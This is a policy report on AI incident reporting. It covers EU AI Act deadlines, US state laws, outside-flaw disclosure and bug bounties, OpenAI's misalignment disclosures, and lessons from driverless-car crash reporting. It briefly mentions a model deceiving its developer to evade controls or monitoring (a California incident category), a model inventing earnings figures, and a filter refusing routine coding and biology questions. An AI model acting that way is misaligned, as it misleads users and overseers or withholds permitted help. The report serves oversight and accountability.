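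### When a developer's fix breaks the product

Fable's new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, after the model returned, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

A fix like this could break the CV tool. Suppose an employer is hiring a security specialist, and the best applicants' CVs describe finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A filter might flag those CVs and send them to an older model, while the main model scores everyone else. If the older model's scores are five points lower, an applicant who deserved 73 gets 68 and misses the cut-off of 70. The applicants with the most relevant experience would be the most likely to lose points. The developer may send a notice each time, but it goes to the software company's server, where perhaps nobody reads it.

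Version pinning (requesting a specific dated version of the model) solves only part of the problem and can also preserve a dangerous fault. The developer may still change the filters around a pinned model, and pinned versions expire. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces (2026) warned that two Claude versions dated May 2025 would stop working on 15 June 2026, after which requests would return errors with no automatic replacement.

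A developer cannot give months of notice for an urgent security fix without leaving the vulnerability open, but when it releases the fix, it can still tell suppliers which kinds of request are affected. If the model refuses to process a CV, the supplier should send it to a recruiter instead of scoring it zero.

### Flaws that outsiders find

Outside researchers find many faults that companies miss, but they often have no safe or obvious way to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would use a standard report form that covers the affected versions and how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for those who report. A shared system would then pass each report to every company it concerns, because the same flaw often affects several models. In the CV example,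 one report about parental leave could reach both the supplier and the developer.

Researchers need legal protection because good testing can look like an attack. Many developers' terms of use forbid getting around safeguards, and researchers who do so can lose their accounts or be sued. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish good-faith testing, usually on condition that researchers avoid harming users and give the company time to fix the flaw. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who sends invented CVs through the hiring tool may need permission from the supplier, the developer and an employer. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for discrimination may not count.

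Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across a wide range of topics. Most AI bounties cover security and misuse, so someone who finds that a model undervalues foreign degrees may earn nothing and have nowhere to send the evidence.

Companies also need to decide which reports to handle first. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a reporting programme on the platform HackerOne and proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have settled the June dispute faster, but Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft,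 Google and other partners, and developers would benefit from a scale that rated most flaws as minor. The scale also does not cover unfair treatment of applicants.

### Stopping a service that people need

Whether to stop a system depends on what people would use instead. Suppose the supplier suspects the parental-leave fault and needs two days to confirm it. Switching off the ranking would delay about 67,000 applications by two days, which would do employers little harm. Leaving it on would give about 1,300 people an unfairly low score if the fault is real. Even if the supplier thinks the chance of that is only one in ten, leaving the ranking on would wrong about 130 people on average, so the supplier should switch it off.

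Suspension may not be the right answer for a system that sets off alarms on a hospital ward. If the system misses one emergency in 100 and nurses would miss five without it, switching it off harms patients. Yet Article 26(5) contains no exception for services that people need. A hospital could argue that the system does not "present a risk" if the alternative is worse, but it would be safer to have a partial stop ready, such as keeping the alarms on while a nurse also checks patients every hour.

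*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions on Fable and Mythos, and that dozens of experts warned the restrictions could weaken American cyber defences. The restrictions deprived defenders of a tool for finding flaws but did not affect any other models attackers had.

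Stopping a system is much easier when a tested replacement is ready. Willing quotes an executive at the data company Oxylabs who advises businesses to use more than one AI provider. For the CV tool, the supplier would need more than a contract with another developer, because another model will score the same CVs differently. The supplier would have to choose a suitable cut-off for the replacement and check it for bias in advance. If the supplier also covers the replacement in its original assessment under the EU Act, switching models in an emergency should not count as a substantial modification.

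## Reporting incidents to the authorities

The supplier protects future applicants to the 500 employers it serves by switching off its ranking. But another company may have built a rival CV tool on the same updated model, and that tool may still be deducting nine points from applicants who mention parental leave. The two companies have little reason to talk to each other. If one of them reports the fault to an authority, the authority can warn the other and check that the first has fixed it.

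### What a reporting duty consists of

A law on incident reporting has to specify which events count, who reports them, to whom, how quickly and with what information. It also has to specify who else may see the report and what the recipient does with it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting schemes in nine American industries on similar points, and also compares their purposes.

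The choice of trigger largely determines how many reports authorities receive and how early. Wei and Heim divide the development of an incident into four stages. In the hiring example, a model that undervalues parental leave is a hazard. When a supplier connects that model to a hiring tool, it creates a situation in which the hazard can cause harm. If the tool marks an applicant down but the recruiter reads the CV and invites the person anyway, that is a near miss. If the recruiter rejects the applicant because of the score, it is a harm event. Requiring reports only after harm produces fewer of them, and they come too late for the first victims, while a duty to report hazards would cover almost every model, since all models have known weaknesses.

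What must be reported also depends on a government's concerns. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to report illegal content to the government. This requirement does little to help an applicant whom an AI system has scored unfairly.

### High-risk systems: Article 73

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

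- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses fall outside the definition because the harm must have happened. If the supplier catches the parental-leave fault in a test before any employer uses the new version, it has nothing to report under Article 73.

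DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised. The European Commission's draft guidance fills some of the gaps. It counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions, according to the law firm Hunton. This definition is broad, so the type of harm has to distinguish reportable faults from ordinary ones. For property, Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that it matters how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. For the environment, the draft refers to existing directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage.

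Incidents involving hiring tools will mostly concern fundamental rights, and that part of the definition in Article 3(49) does not include the word "serious". Read literally, it could require a report about a single unlawful rejection. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, gives the example of a recruitment system that systematically discriminates by ethnicity or gender across a significant number of applicants. Some threshold of this kind is sensible, because authorities could not handle a report about every unfair score, but the Article does not contain one.

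The word "indirectly" matters in hiring because a recruiter usually makes the final decision. Standard Intelligence compares this to a case where a doctor relies on a system's incorrect analysis and harms a patient. The system contributed to the harm even though the doctor chose the treatment. By the same reasoning, a recruiter's decision to reject an applicant does not excuse the supplier from reporting.

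The supplier must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also sets outer limits:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several member states
- ten days for a death
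- fifteen days for everything else.

It is less clear when these periods begin. Article 73 counts them from when the supplier "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. This probably refers to the deployer only where the deployer has to make the report, but an authority could argue that the supplier's period starts once the deployer knows. A supplier could respond that an event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so nobody is aware of one until that link is at least likely. Taylor Wessing likewise describes the deadlines as running once the supplier knows of a potential incident and has established a likely link. That reading gives suppliers a reason to investigate slowly. A supplier can avoid the argument by sending an incomplete first report, which Article 73 allows, and completing it later.

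Under Article 26(5), an employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the supplier, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the employer cannot reach the supplier, it takes over the supplier's reporting duty. This could matter if a small software company has gone out of business while its customers are still using the tool.

After reporting, the supplier must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with the advice to restore the older model quickly. The supplier can switch off the ranking at once, save its instructions, settings and test results, and notify the authorities before changing anything else. But if the developer hosts the model, only the developer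 can preserve the faulty version.

The report goes to the authority in each member state where the incident occurred, so a supplier with affected customers in eight countries may have to file eight reports. Each authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the applicants.

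When one company makes both the model and the product, Orrick notes that incident reports go to the AI Office instead, so a developer that sold its own CV tool would report there. A national authority that wanted action against the tool would have to ask the AI Office. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Union expects the AI Office to answer within four months on whether it will use its powers, and the tool could keep rejecting people during that time.

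Under Article 73, suppliers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the rules on medical devices already cover injuries to patients. The same limit applies to suppliers of hiring, credit and similar systems if other EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on them.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The delay does limited harm while almost no system is formally high-risk. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties affected by the postponement, which supports the view that suppliers of hiring tools do not have to report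 incidents before December 2027. But they need the final guidance well before then, because they have to base their monitoring plans and customer instructions on it.

### The most capable models: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk already have a reporting duty. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

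The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for developers that sign its safety chapter, whereas the Act requires only that they report without "undue delay". Signatories commit to a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's parameters, even if nobody has used the stolen copy to harm anyone.

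The first report can be short. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. By then it should be able to give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause and the response. Under the Code, the developer should also tell the AI Office about related patterns from monitoring, including data on near misses, which don't trigger a report on their own. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

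The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives a company's lawyers one less reason to delay, but it does not guarantee that the AI Office will ignore a violation that the report reveals.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company recognises incidents, which it must do before it can report them. The company learns of potential incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is, then investigate its cause and effects. The company also analyses whether any law requires a report. OpenAI's internal definition of an incident is deliberately broader than the legal ones. This is good practice because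 staff can start responding before lawyers have classified the event. However, the framework sets no time limits for these steps, and a careful investigation could easily take more than two days.

Another difficulty is that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. An unreleased model in a laboratory may not be part of any system on the market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

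### Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws use the term "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
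- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In California, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is hurt. If thieves copy a model's parameters and do nothing with them for a year, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to California during that time, whereas a signatory of the EU Code must report it within five days. This is a serious gap, since a warning is most useful before the thieves act. The deception category is also hard to apply, because the developer has to decide whether the behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe and has an interest in deciding that it does not.

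California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline is 24 hours, and the developer should warn a body that can act, such as the police. As of December 2026, only California's duty is in force. Once the other two laws apply, a developer covered by all three will have to be ready to report within 72 hours, so California's longer deadline will make little practical difference.

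California requires only four things in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers can file these reports confidentially. Members of the public can also use it, so an outside researcher or a worried employee can report an incident without waiting for the company. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which are due every three months unless the developer tells Cal OES of another reasonable schedule.

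The reports are exempt from public records requests, so developers can describe a weakness without making it public, but outsiders cannot check whether a company reported a particular event. The office may share the reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

The first public account of the scheme is due on 1 January 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* describes an annual report to the legislature on critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. Anonymising it will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description of one incident could identify the company. The office may therefore publish little more than totals. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could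 mean that the year was safe, that the definition was narrow or that companies failed to report.

### The deadlines together

An AI incident can also be a data breach or a security incident, and other EU laws set their own deadlines for reporting these. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data. The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in important sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital elements, whose reporting duties began in September 2026.

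| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Supplier of a high-risk system, to national market surveillance authorities | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
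| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer, to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
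| US state laws, urgent cases | Frontier developer, to a suitable authority | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| GDPR | Organisation that decides how the data are used, to the data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a covered sector, to the national cybersecurity team or authority | Significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report within a month |
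| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, to the national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report |

Requiring a warning first and details later is probably the best design in the table, because the authority learns quickly that something is wrong and the company does not have to guess at the cause. Article 73 permits an incomplete first report but does not set a separate, shorter deadline for it.

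In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single online entry point for several of these reports and a 96-hour GDPR deadline. Both changes are part of a separate proposed law on data protection and privacy, which was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery.

### The parental-leave fault

Suppose the supplier first sells the CV tool in January 2028, after the hiring rules begin, and has customers in France, Germany, Spain and Italy. The developer's model is classed as having systemic risk, and the developer has signed the Code. On 14 February the developer updates the model. On Monday 6 March a recruiter in Lyon notices odd scores, copies ten CVs, adds parental leave to each copy and finds that the copies score about nine points lower.

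The employer must tell the supplier immediately and then the French authority. On Tuesday the supplier repeats the test, gets the same result and switches off the ranking. It must then decide whether this is a serious incident. Women take parental leave more often than men, so the lower scores are probably indirect sex discrimination, which EU law prohibits. About 14,000 people have received scores that are too low over three weeks, enough to meet even a strict threshold for scale.

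The deadline depends on whether the infringement is "widespread". The Act's definition includes cases where the same company engages in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. Because four countries are affected, the supplier should assume it has two days and report by Thursday 9 March. If the fault had affected only French employers, the supplier would probably have until 22 March. A cautious supplier would count from the employer's discovery on Monday, which makes both deadlines a day earlier.

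By Thursday, the supplier can give the date of the update, the size of the effect, the number of people affected and the steps it has taken. It probably cannot explain why the model changed without the developer's help. If the supplier asks on Thursday and the developer accepts that its model was probably involved, the developer has until 24 March under the Code to tell the AI Office. The developer may reply that the model was never meant to score parents and that the supplier's instructions caused the problem.

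The authorities could therefore hold separate reports about the same fault from the employer, the supplier and the developer. National authorities pass the reports they receive on to the Commission, whose staff could connect them, but only if each report includes the model version.

None of the other laws in the table applies. The American laws do not apply because nobody has been injured and no catastrophic risk has materialised. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline applies to security breaches, and an unfair score is not a security breach. If the update had shown details of one employer's applicants to another employer, the supplier would have had to alert the affected employers without undue delay. Each employer would then have had 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, and would also have had to tell the applicants if the risk to them was high. Applicants are therefore more likely to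 be told by an employer about a leaked CV than about an unfair score.

If the same fault appeared in December 2026, probably only the developer would have a duty to report it, and the developer might never hear about it.

### Voluntary disclosure and public databases

Many worrying events fit none of these legal categories. OpenAI published six such cases on 16 September 2026, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model acts against what its developer or user intended. In one case, a model could not retrieve a company's earnings data and made up figures instead. That could mislead an investor, but making up figures in a single task is far less serious than a catastrophe.

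*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will publish it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI allows twelve business days, which is at least 16 calendar days, slightly longer than most of the legal deadlines for serious harm. Complex cases, generally those involving other companies, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree.

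The framework covers much more than the law does, and OpenAI says it favours disclosure when an event's significance is uncertain. OpenAI publishes the reports, so competitors and researchers can learn from them. One of the first six cases dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication, and a deadline should shorten such delays. But OpenAI decides what qualifies and which deadline applies. Appeals go to the company's own senior leaders, who also have to consider its reputation and sales.

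OpenAI justified the framework by saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which has explicit deadlines. Both are partly right, because the Code is clear about deaths, breaches and other listed harms but would not require a report about invented earnings figures that harmed nobody.

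Public databases collect reports of AI incidents from outside the companies. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database accept submissions from anyone, filter them and publish the results. In 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched its AI Incidents Monitor, which searches the web for news reports of incidents and classifies them.

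These sources are useful for harms that people can see, such as a fake video of a politician, but poor at finding faults like the parental-leave one, which appears only when somebody compares thousands of scores. Wei and Heim find that the databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat, and that companies and governments have not committed to supporting them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. A rise in entries may also reflect more press interest in AI, so the totals are a weak measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

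A shared format would at least make reports easier to combine. In 2025 the OECD proposed one with 29 items, such as the date, the type of harm and the system involved. Seven of the items are mandatory. The European Commission says it wants its reporting to align with the OECD's work. If the supplier's report to France and the developer's report to the AI Office used the same fields, software could match them by model and date.

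### Mandatory, voluntary or both

The case for mandatory reporting rests mainly on incentives. If reporting a fault would cost a supplier €300,000 in lost customers, and an unreported fault has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, staying silent costs less on average unless exposure would cost more than €3 million. A legal duty can raise that cost through penalties, but it works poorly if authorities almost never discover unreported faults. A duty also protects honest companies from looking worse than their rivals. If OpenAI published six incidents and a competitor published none, a customer might wrongly conclude that the competitor's models were safer.

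Mandatory schemes must define which incidents to report, and companies will argue about the definitions. A fixed list of harms can miss a new kind of failure, while a broad definition can overwhelm a small authority with trivial reports. Companies that fear penalties may also have lawyers remove everything useful from a report. Voluntary schemes can cover near misses and unusual events that lawmakers didn't anticipate, and people may describe their own mistakes more frankly. However, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part, so the number of voluntary reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents.

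Much of this disagreement is about whether a scheme is meant to help people learn or to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim find that schemes rarely do both well, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. The EU has nevertheless combined the two. According to the summary of the draft guidance in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the purposes of Article 73 are early warning, accountability, timely correction and transparency. The authority that receives the supplier's report can also order the product off the market.

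Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals may require separate schemes. For AI, companies would have to report serious harm to a regulator, while engineers, recruiters and researchers could confidentially report near misses to a body with no power to punish them. The US aviation regulator already runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Separate channels would suit AI because no single party sees the whole of an incident.

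The main objection to a confidential reporting channel is that a company could use it to conceal an incident it should have reported to the regulator. A scheme can prevent this by stating that a voluntary report never replaces a mandatory one. It is harder to convince companies that the confidential body will not share their information with the regulator, and a single leak could end their cooperation. Splitting reports between two bodies could also hide a pattern that a single body would have noticed, unless the confidential body can pass on the technical details without naming who supplied them.

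A combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting still looks best for hiring tools. A supplier whose tool has marked down 14,000 parents should have to tell an authority. If a supplier instead caught the fault the day before release, it has learned something that could help every company using the same model, and it would be more willing to share this if doing so did not invite an inspection. EU law provides the mandatory part. For the voluntary part, the supplier could submit its near miss to a public database, but the developer and other suppliers might not see it there.

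## Results from driverless cars and medical AI

US regulators have required companies to report harm from medical devices since 1984 and crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Companies have filed thousands of these reports, but suppliers of hiring tools have not yet filed any such reports under the EU AI Act.

### The American crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, collects crash reports under its Standing General Order. The order binds only the carmakers, software companies and operators it names. There were 106 of these in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. A Level 2 system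 steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

A crash counts if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended. Without that window, the figures would omit a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. The table gives the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

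| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, someone taken to hospital, an air bag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

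The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. This is stricter than Article 73 of the EU AI Act, under which a supplier can argue that no deadline runs until it has established a likely causal link. A company that misses NHTSA's deadline faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

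Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. The amendment also stopped requiring most duplicate reports, reports of many minor scrapes, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, there had been speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA now expects reporting to take the industry about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,300, and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

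The longer deadline has probably done little harm so far in the most visible cases, because a company has good reason to call the regulator at once. On 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA that one of its cars had struck a child near a school earlier that day (NHTSA, 2026). It filed the required report five days later.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted 1,493 separate crashes involving the most automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. For cars and other light vehicles, the number rose from 148 in 2022 to 295 in 2023 and 495 in 2024, and there were 434 in the first half of 2025. These vehicles also drove much further, so the increase does not necessarily mean they became less safe. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix alone more than tripled between 2023 and 2024.

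Many of the crashes were also somebody else's fault. Espeland found 303 sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, and in 94% of them the other vehicle hit the automated one. Some happened because a passenger opened a door into traffic. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

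Comparing companies is harder still, because incident counts don't account for how far each company's cars drove. In the data available in June 2026, Tesla had 18 incidents since launching its robotaxis in Austin and Waymo had about 697, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*. Waymo's count was nearly 40 times Tesla's, but Tesla had very few robotaxis on the road. If, hypothetically, Tesla's cars had driven 2 million miles and Waymo's 200 million, Tesla would have had 9 incidents per million miles and Waymo about 3.5. If Tesla's had driven 20 million miles, its rate would have been 0.9, lower than Waymo's.

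Nobody outside Tesla can say which is closer to the truth, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its own figure, 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, but other companies do not, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service, which are hard to interpret without mileage.

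Crash counts can even make carmakers with better monitoring look less safe. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data after every crash will know about more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to complain. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this, particularly for Level 2 cars, which mostly belong to private owners.

The reports are much more useful when combined with mileage data, but they take a lot of work to prepare. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then read the descriptions and excluded events that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off or were not really crashes, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would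 have reported only 22% of these to the police.

Sixty-four of the crashes in that 22% involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 901,500 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the city streets where they operate, and it agrees with earlier studies that used other methods. It does not apply to other companies' cars. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

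The researchers had to rely on companies' accounts, but the companies had redacted parts of nearly all of them and had redacted some completely. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the account, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, which are among the things an outsider would most want to know. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on an investigation that had to work from such redacted records.

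Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month by location and by whether a person was supervising. In May 2026, NHTSA refused to require mileage reports. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This approach is reasonable for finding defects, since a cluster of similar crashes can point to a fault whatever the mileage. It is less helpful to a city that wants to know whether the robotaxis on its streets are safe, and operators already know how far their cars drive.

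### What the reports lead to, and what they miss

In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Avride after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The order is meant to work this way, although three and a half months is a long time to leave a fault in software that a company can update remotely.

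Crash reports miss unsafe driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Nobody was hit, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order did not require a report. NHTSA opened its investigation because of the news coverage, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received a software fix.

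Waymo's update may not have fixed its vehicles' school bus safety violations. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. A company that says it has fixed a fault should therefore have to show that the fault no longer occurs in use. NHTSA still declines to collect reports of near misses, saying that they would add to companies' work.

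### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to the Justice Department, the software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She was severely injured.

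The rules at the time required a report within one day and another after ten days. Both of Cruise's reports left out the dragging, according to the American Association for Justice. Cruise disclosed it in an update the following month. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and that the footage Cruise first showed the department ended when the car first stopped. But Cruise said it had shown the department the full video.

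Carscoops (2024) reports that Cruise's then chief executive wanted to show NHTSA only a four-second clip. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to rely on the full video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found no proof of intent to deceive.

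| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise stops driverless operation nationwide |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive resigns |
| June 2024 | California's Public Utilities Commission fines Cruise $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
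| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

Cruise's agreement with NHTSA also required the company to file regular reports on its operations and meet officials every quarter (Insurance Journal, 2024). The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. California could take them away because it licenses driverless taxis. The supplier of a CV tool needs no permit, though an EU authority will be able to order a faulty tool off the market.

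Cruise's omission also came to light because a camera had recorded the crash and the regulator asked for the recording. If a supplier of hiring AI left part of an incident out of its report, an authority would need the logs and a working copy of the model version used at the time to detect the omission.

### Britain's division between maker and operator

One company is responsible for both the software and the fleet of Waymo robotaxis, so it is usually clear which company to contact. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for cases where different companies are responsible for each. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

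Under the Act, every self-driving vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company is responsible for how the vehicle drives while the authorisation lasts. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver meets. If the vehicle travels without anyone able to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

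The Act calls a person in the driving seat the user-in-charge. They cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but they must take over when the car signals that they must, and they remain responsible for things such as insurance. The EU AI Act has no comparable protection for a recruiter who relies on a CV tool.

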